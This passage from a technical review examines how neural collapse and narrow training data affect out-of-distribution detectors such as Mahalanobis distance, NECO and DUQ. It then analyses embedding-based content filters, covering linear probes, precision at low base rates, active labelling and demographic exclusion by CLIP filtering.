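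Results for the plain version vary widely because of these details. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, Kamoi and Kobayashi reported an AUC of 93.92%, while Ray measured 60.66%. Ray's network was also less accurate as a classifier, at 87% compared with 94%.

### The dispute over neural collapse

Neural collapse pulls the embeddings of each class's training images toward one point, which could make unfamiliar inputs stand out or pull them in too. In the 512-number example, suppose longer training halves the standard deviation along the faint directions, from 0.01 to 0.005. If an unfamiliar object still shifts the embedding by 0.5, its contribution to the squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 2,500 to 10,000. If the shift shrinks to 0.25, the contribution stays at 2,500, and if it shrinks to 0.1, the contribution falls to 400. Collapse therefore helps this detector only if training shrinks the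 shifts caused by unfamiliar objects by a smaller factor than it shrinks ordinary variation.

The dispute is about objects that were absent from training. If collapse were complete, the embedding would contain nothing to distinguish a mattress labelled "road" from real road, so no detector that relies on the embedding could detect it.

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2024), in *NECO*, argue that collapse leaves unfamiliar inputs outside the space that the classes occupy. They trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and tracked the average embedding of images from other collections. As training continued, this average became nearly perpendicular to the average of every CIFAR-10 class. Their detector measures how much of an embedding's length lies within the top principal components:

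NECO(*z*) = ‖*Pz*‖ / ‖*z*‖

where *P* projects onto those components. A low value indicates an unfamiliar input.

However, their evidence and theorem concern only the average of the unfamiliar embeddings. That average could be perpendicular to a class even if none of the embeddings were, for example if half pointed toward the class and half away from it.

In the 512-number example, a mattress lowers NECO from 0.9998 to 0.9985. This drop would be easy to detect because NECO varies by just 0.00003 between ordinary images. For vision transformers, though, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the classifier's highest class score. If that score varied by even 1% between ordinary images, the variation would hide the drop.

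Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, use two other properties of collapse: each class lines up with its weight vector in the classifier, and the classes spread outward, so familiar embeddings tend to be longer than unfamiliar ones. Their detector, NCI, adds the two effects:

NCI(*z*) = cos(*w*_c, *z* − *μ*)‖*w*_c‖ + α‖*z*‖₁

Here *c* is the predicted class, *μ* is the average training embedding, ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the embedding's entries, and α weights the length term. A low total indicates an unfamiliar input. Liu and Qin use this account to explain why nearest-neighbor detection, which measures clustering, does well on CIFAR-10, while the energy score, which depends on length, does well on ImageNet.

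Both detectors build on neural collapse, but if the classifier's weights have no component along the mattress's direction, NCI would miss the mattress and NECO, in its basic form, would catch it. The shift changes the cosine in NCI by only about 0.1% of its value. It also makes the embedding slightly longer, which NCI scores as more familiar.

Exploiting collapse doesn't guarantee good results on standard tests either. *BootOOD* (2025) compares detectors on a classifier for 200 ImageNet classes. On unfamiliar images that resembled the training classes, NECO had an AUC of 55.89%, barely better than guessing, and ViM had 78.68%. On images that differed more, NECO had 81.38% and ViM had 91.26%.

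Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, make the broadest case that collapse helps detection. They measured collapse and performance at different layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers that had collapsed more were better at detecting unfamiliar images (correlation 0.77), but did worse when the researchers trained new readouts on them to recognize classes from other datasets (correlation −0.60).

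They therefore designed a network that avoids collapse in the encoder and forces it in a projector placed after the encoder. Detection had an FPR@95 of 65.10% from the projector and 87.62% from the encoder. New readouts had an error rate of 66.36% on the projector and 41.85% on the encoder. For a rare concept an engineer already knows about, the encoder would be the better place to fit a probe, even if the detector uses the projector.

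The correlations come from layers of a single network, and layers differ in more than how far they have collapsed. Other results in the same paper do not fit the rule that more collapse goes with better detection. A projector with one layer instead of two collapsed slightly more by the within-class measure (NC1), but its FPR@95 was 87.37%. With a small vision transformer, the new design lowered FPR@95 from 90.17% to 83.16%, although its projector had collapsed less than the ordinary network. Harun and colleagues also scored detection only with energy, which does not depend on directions the classifier does not use, so their results do not show how collapse affects Mahalanobis or residual detectors.

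Ray reached the opposite conclusion using CenterLoss, a loss term that pulls each embedding toward the center of its class. On CIFAR-10, it made the classes more compact but lowered the average AUC for detecting unfamiliar images from 94.83% to 93.66%. Ray suggests that overly tight classes leave less room between them for unfamiliar inputs and distort the covariance matrix.

This is weak evidence because the comparison uses one training run of each version. Five runs with CenterLoss averaged 93.37% with a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so the gap of 1.17 points is only about 1.4 standard deviations. The version without CenterLoss did beat the best of those five runs (94.48%). Ray's final detector also combined the Mahalanobis distance with two other measures and was trained on examples of unfamiliar images, including house numbers, so the result is weak evidence about any single formula.

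The larger comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggests that the degree of collapse affects which detector works best. They ranked 22 detectors on networks trained on four small image collections and measured collapse in eight ways. Networks with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 in four training setups. The correlations remained significant after the researchers accounted for how well each network handled familiar images.

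In their convolutional networks, which had collapsed strongly, energy and the highest class score worked best on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, while detectors based on the positions of classes and decision boundaries worked better on images that differed more. In fine-tuned vision transformers, which had collapsed much less, residual methods and related ones that measure reconstruction error were among the best in every category. These results fit the findings that energy benefits from collapse and that faint directions carry useful signals in other networks. *CORE* (2026) reports that the residual holds more information about an image's class in transformers than in convolutional networks.

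The pattern does not prove that collapse causes the difference, because the transformers also had a different design and had been pretrained on other images. It also has limited practical use. A program that chose detectors from the collapse measurements alone worked well when Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier moved from one type of convolutional network to another, but on a varied set of 47 ImageNet models it did only about as well as a random selection of the same size.

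The unfamiliar images in their tests came from different collections, such as house numbers and textures, so the whole image was foreign. A mattress on an ordinary road changes only a small part of the scene. Their training sets also lacked the extreme class imbalance that merges rare classes. They suggest, but have not tested, that such merging would distort the classifier's weights and that detectors based on class scores would deteriorate first.

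## When training on narrow data hides unfamiliar inputs

A carmaker's training images may all come from one type of camera, mounted at one height and pointed at roads. The features these images share don't help a classifier tell one class from another, so training doesn't reward the encoder for representing them. If the embeddings leave these features out, a detector that uses the embeddings may fail to flag an image that lacks them, even one as different from a road scene as a handwritten digit.

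*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an input of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a little noise, the label depends only on the sign of *x*₁, so the most accurate classifier ignores *x*₂. After training, it gives the same output whether *x*₂ is 0 or 1,000. Whether this is a mistake depends on what *x*₂ measures. The classifier should flag an absurd medical reading but not an absurd temperature on a distant planet, even though the training labels are the same in both cases.

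### Feature collapse in uncertainty estimation

Van Amersfoort and colleagues call it feature collapse when an encoder gives unfamiliar inputs the same embeddings as familiar ones. This can happen without dimensional collapse, since an encoder could use every direction in its embedding space and still give dogs the same embeddings as cats.

Their detector, DUQ, learns a center *e*_c for each class and scores an input by its distance from that center:

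*K*_c = exp(−‖*W*_c *f*(*x*) − *e*_c‖² / 2*n*σ²)

Here *f*(*x*) is the embedding, *W*_c is a matrix of weights for class *c*, *n* is the length of the center and σ sets the scale. If *K*_c is low for every class, DUQ treats the input as unfamiliar. To discourage feature collapse, the researchers add a penalty to the training loss:

λ(‖∇ₓ Σ *K*_c‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how sensitive the sum of the scores is to small changes in the input, and the penalty discourages both too little and too much sensitivity. In a two-dimensional test, penalizing only too much sensitivity gave much worse results. But the sum can still be very sensitive to one kind of change and insensitive to all others. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that collapse remains mathematically possible and that they cannot fully explain why the penalty helps.

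SNGP, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), tries to keep distances between embeddings in line with distances between inputs. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write the condition as

*K*_L *d*_I(*x*₁, *x*₂) ≤ *d*_F(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)) ≤ *K*_U *d*_I(*x*₁, *x*₂)

where *d*_I is the distance between two inputs and *d*_F the distance between their embeddings. The lower limit keeps different inputs from landing on the same point. SNGP pursues this condition with spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input. It also replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

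Mukhoti and colleagues found that a simpler method, DDU, works better. It keeps the spectral normalization but trains an ordinary classifier, then fits one Gaussian per class to the embeddings and flags inputs with low density. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, DDU had an AUC of 97.86%, compared with 94.0% for SNGP, 93.71% for DUQ and 94.44% for the softmax scores of an ordinary network. An ensemble of five networks reached 97.73%.

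In another test, they trained networks on handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped in two older network designs, VGG-16 and LeNet, but not in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization. Because the networks also differed in design, the test does not isolate the effect of the normalization.

The choice of input distance limits what these methods can guarantee. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that a suitable distance is hard to choose for complex data such as images. If *d*_I compares pixels, a distant mattress adds very little distance between two images, while dusk adds a lot. The lower limit also cannot hold for every pair of images. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and no continuous function can map all such images to 2,048 numbers without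 giving some different images the same embedding.

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until spectral normalization replaced its gradient penalty. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that limiting how far a network can stretch its inputs may itself increase feature collapse, because the outputs then cluster more tightly around their average.

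### Why a classifier might discard its domain

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, generalize the two-number example to whole datasets. They consider a classifier whose training images all come from one domain, such as X-rays or satellite photographs. They divide each image into domain features *x*_d, which identify the domain, and class features *x*_y, which determine the label. They then describe training as a search for the embedding *z* that minimizes the information-bottleneck loss:

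*L* = *I*(*x*; *z*) − β*I*(*z*; *y*)

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable carries about another. The first term penalizes everything the embedding retains about the image, and the second rewards what it retains about the label *y*.

The proof compares embeddings that retain everything relevant to the label. The second term is the same for all of them, so the embedding with the least information overall has the lowest loss. Domain features are independent of the class features that determine the label, so retaining one increases the first term without changing the second. The best embedding therefore contains no information about domain features, or *I*(*x*_d; *z*) = 0, which the researchers call domain feature collapse. Such a model might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because its embedding doesn't retain color.

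The argument depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that domain and class features are independent, but a camera's blur, for example, affects how every object looks. It also assumes that training compresses the embedding as far as possible, but an ordinary classifier minimizes cross-entropy, which has no term for how much information the embedding retains about the image.

Yang and colleagues accept that real compression may be incomplete, and use Fano's inequality to cover that case. If half of all images are foreign and the embedding contains *I* bits of information about which ones, the error rate *e* of any detector satisfies

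−*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) ≥ 1 − *I*

With 0.1 bit, every possible detector is wrong at least 32% of the time.

Even with full compression, the theorem doesn't prove that an encoder is insensitive to foreign domains, because the loss depends only on the training images. Suppose every training image is in color, and an encoder adds 1,000 to one number in its embedding whenever an image is black and white. That never happens in training, so it doesn't affect the loss, but any distance-based detector would flag a black-and-white image. The theorem explains why training doesn't reward such sensitivity, but a network could still have it from pretraining or as a side effect of learning other features.

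### Foreign images and unseen classes

Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on 11 narrow image collections. They held out a third of the classes in each collection as unseen classes from the same domain, and took foreign images from eight other collections. For comparison, they used DINOv2, which had been pretrained on varied images, without training it further.

A follow-up paper by the same researchers repeats many of their false-positive figures and defines FPR@95 as the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones, which reverses the usual definition. The figures below follow the reversed definition. They are averages over ten of the collections, because the researchers left out an unusually varied set of rock photographs.

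| Encoder | Detector | Foreign domains | Unseen classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | Nearest neighbors | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbors | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Softmax confidence | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbors | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis distance | 16.2% | 59.9% |

The two DINOv2 rows are the best evidence that narrow training does harm, because the encoders share a design and starting weights. Fine-tuning on a narrow collection made the detector much worse at flagging foreign images but somewhat better at flagging unseen classes.

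A mattress on the road is closer to the second problem, because the image still shows a road through the same camera. On unseen classes, every combination tested averaged at least 59.9%. The frozen encoder's 0.9% is therefore encouraging for a car whose camera feed is replaced with something else entirely, but not for a car approaching a mattress.

The paper's most prominent example is a classifier of colon tissue. The abstract reports an FPR@95 of 53% for handwritten digits, but in the detailed results, 53.0% is the average over all eight collections of unfamiliar images. The figure is 38.2% for digits alone, which is still poor for images that look nothing like tissue, and 96.1% for photographs of textures.

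These figures all come from softmax confidence, which ignores any direction the classifier's weights don't use. With the Mahalanobis distance, the same network's embeddings gave an average of 12.5%, and 13.2% on textures. The embeddings therefore contained most of the information that softmax confidence missed.

The researchers propose a two-stage detector called domain filtering. The first stage uses DINOv2's frozen embeddings to find an image's nearest neighbors in the training set, and flags the image if those neighbors are farther away than they are for 99% of training images. The remaining images go to an ordinary detector that uses the classifier's own embeddings. When that detector also used nearest neighbors, domain filtering lowered the ResNet-50's figure for foreign domains from 25.8% to 2.5% and barely changed the figure for unseen classes.

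The filter inevitably flags about 1% of ordinary images. It also needs a clean training set, because a few odd images can make the threshold much looser. The rock collection included what appears to be a marble countertop, and the filter missed 52.5% of foreign images there. Setting the threshold to accept 98% of training images instead of 99% reduced that to 27.9%.

### The geometric version of the argument

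In the follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), Yang and colleagues restate the problem in terms of variance and call it Domain-Sensitivity Collapse. They start from the split of the covariance matrix into variation between classes and within them:

Σ = Σ_between + Σ_within

If training shrinks the second part, nearly all the variance lies in the class subspace, which has at most *C* − 1 dimensions and is spanned by the averages of the *C* classes. The researchers write *z*_⊥ for the part of an embedding outside this subspace and assume that its average squared length is at most τ².

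Their main theorem concerns *S*, the score of a nearest-neighbor detector:

*W*₁(*S*_familiar, *S*_unfamiliar) ≤ *L*_k ε + 4*L*_k τ²

*W*₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images, ε is how much the two groups differ inside the class subspace, and *L*_k is at most 1. If unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones inside the subspace and both have little outside it, their scores should therefore be almost the same. A second result gives a similar limit for softmax confidence and energy. This limit is even tighter when the classifier's weights hardly use directions outside the subspace.

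The theorem does not hold as stated, because its proof bounds the change in squared distance, but the score is an unsquared distance. Suppose familiar embeddings have collapsed exactly onto their class points, and each unfamiliar embedding lies 0.1 away from a class point, outside the subspace. Then ε is 0 and τ is 0.1, so according to the formula the scores can differ by at most 0.04. But familiar images all score 0 and unfamiliar ones all score 0.1, so the detector separates them perfectly.

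Even with the formula corrected, the conclusion would not fully follow. A small difference in scores between familiar and unfamiliar images hides the unfamiliar ones only if scores for familiar images vary by a similar amount, and collapse reduces that variation too.

The paper's argument that the Mahalanobis distance also fails depends on λ, the constant that engineers add to each variance for stability. This constant limits the contribution of the outside directions to roughly τ²/λ, which is small only if λ is much larger than τ².

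### Whether the signal is erased or faint

The theorem assumes that unfamiliar images, like familiar ones, have little of their embedding outside the class subspace. Yang and colleagues measured this in ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on eight narrow collections, with five choices of held-out classes for each. In 38 of the 40 cases, unfamiliar images had more of their embedding outside the subspace on average than familiar ones. The same was true in 28 of the 30 cases from the six strongly collapsed collections.

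So the encoders did respond to unfamiliar images in directions that familiar images barely use, which is evidence against erasure, at least as a general rule. But a minority of the unfamiliar images could account for the difference in averages, so we can't infer from it how many unfamiliar images a detector could catch.

For each collection, the table gives FPR@95 for foreign domains and the ratio of effective rank to the number of training classes. A ratio near 1 indicates strong collapse.

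| Training images | Effective rank per class | Energy | Nearest neighbors | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 0.86 | 70.7% | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| Clothing | 0.88 | 15.8% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| Food | 0.97 | 62.9% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| Kidney tissue | 1.06 | 79.2% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Yoga poses | 1.13 | 34.1% | 33.9% | 30.2% |
| Satellite images | 1.15 | 50.1% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Garbage | 13.17 | 35.0% | 31.8% | 14.5% |
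| Rocks | 61.58 | 70.6% | 60.4% | 46.5% |

The kidney classifier has collapsed strongly, and the energy detector does terribly on it. But the Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies faint directions, does better there than on any other collection, so the signal was faint but recoverable. On food, all three detectors do badly. The embeddings may have lost the relevant information, or they may hold it in a form that none of these detectors can use.

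Yang and colleagues kept the garbage and rock collections as controls because the classes in them vary a lot internally, which prevents strong collapse. If collapse were the main reason detectors fail, they should do well on both collections, but the Mahalanobis distance detector has its second-worst result on the rock collection. Across all eight collections, less collapse goes with slightly worse results for that detector (rank correlation 0.43), though eight collections are too few to rule out chance.

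The rock result could also have other explanations. The network had only 1,245 training images, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 2,048 numbers, and its classification accuracy was 66.5%. The controls therefore neither confirm nor refute the theory.

### Teaching the encoder what the labels leave out

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called Teacher-Guided Training. It uses frozen DINOv2 as a teacher and removes from the teacher's embedding *u* whatever separates the classes:

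*u*_dom = (*I* − *P*_cls)(*u* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the teacher's average embedding and *P*_cls projects onto the directions in which its class averages differ. What remains describes other properties of the image, such as its style or the equipment that produced it. During training, a small extra network *h* has to predict this remainder from the student encoder's embedding *z*:

*L* = *L*_CE + λ E[1 − cos(*h*(*z*), *u*_dom)]

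*L*_CE is the usual classification loss, and λ now sets the weight of the extra task. After training, the engineer discards the teacher and the extra network, so running the encoder takes no more compute than before.

For a ResNet-50 tested on foreign domains, the paper's abstract reports average improvements in FPR@95 of 11.61 percentage points with the Mahalanobis distance, 10.78 with ViM and 12.87 with nearest neighbors. The detailed results support somewhat smaller gains, averaging 12.3 points for nearest neighbors and only 6.9 for the Mahalanobis distance across the eight collections.

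The gains also varied by collection and detector. The Mahalanobis distance improved from 12.7% to 0.7% on colon tissue but got slightly worse on garbage and yoga poses. Energy worsened from 15.8% to 53.7% on clothing. On yoga poses, effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0 without improving the Mahalanobis result. Adding directions is therefore not enough unless they separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

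For unseen classes from the same domain, the average with the Mahalanobis distance was still around 60% after the new training. The researchers describe this problem as largely unsolved. The method could in principle help with a mattress labelled "road", because the teacher's remainder includes differences between images of the same class. But the extra loss is also an average, so a mattress that appears in one image in 10,000 has as little weight there as in the original loss.

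### Features that training has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem extends beyond narrow data. Any classifier learns features that separate its training classes from one another, but those features need not separate the classes from everything else. For example, a network can learn to tell cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes either from a dog.

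In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the unfamiliar class. Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A plot of the top two principal components showed dogs almost entirely on top of cats. That plot is weak evidence of erasure, because Lampinen and colleagues showed experimentally that such plots can hide features the network represents and uses. The near-chance AUC is stronger evidence, but a trained readout for dogs would settle the matter, and the researchers don't report one.

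They did train such readouts for ImageNet encoders, fitting a linear classifier to each encoder's embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images and testing it on new ones. An ordinary detector has no access to the unfamiliar images in advance, so this readout, which they call an oracle, estimates how well a detector could do with that access. On difficult collections, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. With the largest DINOv2 model, its AUC was more than five percentage points below perfect.

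Li and colleagues go too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible, because the oracle is linear and a more flexible readout might find information it missed. The error is better understood as an upper estimate of how much information the encoder has erased.

The oracle also did better than ordinary detectors, so part of the problem is how those detectors use the embedding. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose how many principal components to keep, the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. In the vision transformers they tested, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the components that worked best for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, as Gula and Bertoldo also found with product defects.

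Showing the classifier unfamiliar images during training helps only partly. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a set of outside images, it became better at detecting most collections of unfamiliar images, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images dropped by more than 10%. A car needs that accuracy too, because it has to recognize pedestrians in rain and at dusk.

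They also tried adding a class for "anything else". They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class but struggled with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. An extra class of ladders and crates might therefore cover mattresses but miss a fallen cyclist, who looks much like the upright cyclists in the training set.

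## Content filters built on embeddings

The operator of a content filter specifies the harm in advance, whereas an out-of-distribution detector has to work without such a specification. For example, a discussion forum that wants to catch threats of violence can write a description of a threat or collect labelled examples. How the filter uses the description or examples largely determines whether it catches a concept that is only faintly represented in the embedding.

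The calculations below reuse the 512-number example, with forum posts instead of road images and a threat instead of the mattress. The threat shifts a post's embedding by 0.5 along one of the 412 faint directions.

### Three designs and one faint threat

The simplest filter is a similarity threshold. The operator embeds a description such as "a threat to hurt someone" and flags every post whose embedding has a cosine with it above a chosen value. This requires no training examples, but it handles faint concepts badly. In the example, the cosine between a random post and the description has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the description's embedding contains the same shift as a real threat, that shared shift raises the cosine by only 0.0025. The filter would mostly flag posts on the same topic as the description, whether or not they contained a threat.

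The problem here is the comparison vector, not the embedding. A vector pointing exactly along the threat direction would have a cosine of about 0.05 with threats, and its cosines with ordinary posts would have a standard deviation of only 0.001. But the embedding of a written description also reflects topic and style, so it is unlikely to point in that direction.

A small classifier trained on frozen embeddings can find the direction itself. A common choice is logistic regression, a linear probe that turns its weighted sum into a probability. As in the mattress example, suitable weights would separate threats from ordinary posts almost perfectly, but they have to be large. To raise the sum by 10, a shift of 0.5 needs a weight of 20, while a more prominent category with a shift of 5 needs a weight of only 2. Engineers usually penalize the squares of the weights, so the penalty for detecting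 the threat is 100 times as large. With only a handful of threats in the training set, missing them can give a lower total loss than detecting them. A weaker penalty or a rescaling of the faint directions would fix this.

The third design is a probe on a language model's activations, the vectors that the model computes at each layer for each token. The probe can use the same arithmetic as the small classifier, but it reads many vectors instead of one that summarizes the whole text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that check a model's output as the model writes it. The probes average the scores of consecutive tokens so that one odd token cannot trigger a flag. Averaging can also help detect a faint concept. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging over 16 tokens reduces it to a quarter, while a signal that runs through the whole passage keeps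 its strength.

Probes add little computation because they read activations the model already produces. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) contrasts them with filters that need a second language model to read the full text. Khatri's *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software that runs probes inside a live service. A probe can either stop a response before the next token or read the activations in the background without slowing it.

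*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) tested probes on the final layer of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B. Their F1 scores on three collections of harmful and harmless text were 99%, 83% and 84%. The paper concludes that safety-relevant information in the model is linearly separable. However, the probes had 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on one of the model's 4,096-number vectors needs only 4,097. The scores show that the information is present, but they are weaker evidence that a linear probe would find it.

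### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good score on a benchmark can translate into a poor filter when the harm is rare. If a share *p* of items is harmful, and the filter has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of its flags that are correct is

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a forum receives 10 million posts, of which one in 100,000 contains a threat. A filter with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% finds 90 of the 100 threats. It also flags about 10,000 harmless posts, so only 0.9% of its flags are correct.

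For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000. If the scores of threats and ordinary posts are normally distributed with equal variance, their means must be 4.4 standard deviations apart for the original filter and 5.6 for the stricter one. Rarer concepts therefore need a stronger signal in the embedding for a filter to detect them with the same precision and recall, regardless of how training affected their directions.

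Benchmarks usually contain a far larger share of harmful items than real traffic does. If half the items in a benchmark are harmful and precision equals recall, an F1 of 83% implies a false-positive rate of 17%. Such a filter would raise about 20,000 false alarms on the forum for every threat it found.

Operators can reduce false alarms by sending flagged posts to a slower, more accurate second filter. If that filter keeps 90% of the real threats and 1% of the false alarms, 81 threats and 100 harmless posts remain, so 45% of the remaining flags are correct. This assumes the two filters make independent mistakes, which may not be true if both use the same embedding. The second filter also cannot recover the ten threats the first one missed.

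### Collecting rare examples

The rates in the forum example are only somewhat more extreme than real ones. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built an early moderation system, reports that 0.04% of a sample of user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At those rates, a filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would be correct in 26% of its flags for self-harm and 13% of its flags for hateful threats.

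Such rates also make training examples hard to find. Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. Part of each batch was random, part had high scores for some harmful category, and part had scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. In each of three test rounds, the model scored 500,000 samples and the researchers selected about 2,000 for labelling. Hateful threats made up 0.03% of randomly chosen samples and 0.67% of those chosen by active learning, which is equivalent to less than one example and about 13 examples in a batch of 2,000.

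Relevant examples helped most where the model had been weakest. Markov and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all recall levels. For self-harm, it rose from 0.063 after training on public data to 0.621 after they added synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled samples from real traffic. For sexual content, a more common category, it rose from 0.698 to 0.943.

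These gains are weak evidence about frozen embeddings, because the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, which could change its embeddings. Their selection method also may not help with faint concepts. If the model confidently gives a kind of harm a low score, examples of that harm enter only the randomly chosen part of the batch, at their natural frequency.

When Markov and colleagues audited their labellers, they checked, for each category, ten items labelled as harmful and ten that the model classified as likely to be harmful. They avoided simple agreement rates because nearly all the items were harmless.

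### Whom a similarity filter excludes

Companies and researchers also filter the training data for new models. A common method embeds each web image and its caption with CLIP and keeps the pair if the cosine between the two vectors exceeds a threshold. This applies the similarity-threshold design at a very large scale, though it tests whether the caption matches the image rather than whether either one is harmful.

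Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied such a filter to 12.8 million image–caption pairs from the CommonPool collection. With a threshold of 0.243, it kept the top 30% of pairs. Of the pairs with English captions, 48% passed. Pairs whose captions mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed much less often than pairs mentioning other identities, and pairs from non-Western websites tended to pass less often than pairs from Western ones.

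In several comparisons, the filter removed a larger share of the data from groups that were already less common, which Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification. Among images with a single face, a commercial face-analysis program labelled 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterward. The pass rates for the two groups differed by only 3.8 percentage points, but that gap changes the proportions considerably when a filter discards 70% of the data.

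Rarity does not explain all of Hong and colleagues' results. When they grouped faces by similarity to a reference set with self-reported race, images in the White group made up 66.8% of the total but passed the filter less often than those in the smaller Black and Latino groups. They also caution that the differences may arise because some websites have more accurate captions than others. They did not test whether the excluded images had lost information in CLIP's embeddings.

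In the same audit, Hong and colleagues found sexually explicit text in 211 of about 400,000 sampled pairs, even though CommonPool's creators had already removed text that a classifier marked as unsafe. Of those 211 pairs, 11 also passed the CLIP filter. CLIP was not trained to detect such material, so it is unsurprising that some got through. These figures do not give the earlier classifier's recall, because the number of explicit captions it caught is unknown.

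### Different images with nearly the same embedding

A filter that compares CLIP embeddings will also have trouble if CLIP places visibly different images close together. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pairs of images whose CLIP embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 but whose DINOv2 embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.6. The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about the differences within 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

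In a related test, CLIP models had to match two images with two short descriptions. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and the ten models averaged between 19.3% and 39.3%. Bigger models and more training data helped mainly with color and the state of objects. No model got more than 26.7% right on orientation, but each type of question had only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by almost seven percentage points. The failures fit the finding that captions leave out much of what an image shows, since web captions rarely mention which way a dog is facing.

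Two embeddings with a high cosine can still preserve the difference between their inputs. In the 512-number example, two posts that are identical except for a threat have a cosine of 0.999, and a trained readout can still tell them apart. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) investigates where the information goes by comparing CLIP with language models that use the same frozen image encoder. On photographs where one object is to the left or right of another, CLIP matched both captions correctly for 1.9% of pairs, while LLaVA-1.5, one of the language models, did so for 93.2%. On the questions from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, CLIP scored 14% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 36%.

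The encoder had therefore kept the information, but mostly outside the summary vector that CLIP uses for comparisons. CLIP divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each, plus one summary vector for the whole image. LLaVA-1.5 takes all 576 patch vectors as input. When Li and colleagues trained a version that received only the summary vector, it scored 8.7% on the left–right pairs, while a version trained in the same way on the patch vectors scored 68.9%. A filter that stores only summary vectors may therefore lose the distinction between left and right, or at least make it too hard for a language model to use.

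CLIP's text encoder adds its own errors. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that language models can identify object parts, such as a wheel, from CLIP's image vectors even when that encoder does so poorly. The choice of layer also matters. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that the vectors of different patches become easier to tell apart in the early layers and much harder in the last ones.

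Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, explain why small objects suffer most. If an encoder averages *N* patch vectors and an object affects only *M* of them, the average moves by

Δ*z* ≈ (*M*/*N*) Δ*x*

where Δ*x* is the typical change in the affected patches. An object that fills one patch out of 576 moves the average by 1/576 of that change, and its effect on squared distance is about 330,000 times smaller than the change in the patch itself.

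The test used computer-generated scenes in which one small colored shape among 10 to 50 others determined the correct answer. The encoder, SigLIP, was frozen. A classifier using a single vector for the whole image answered both versions of a scene correctly in at most 3.5% of cases, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing. A readout that learned which patches to use reached 93.5%, and one given the shape's location reached 99.3%. When the shape appeared alone, the whole-image vectors worked almost perfectly.

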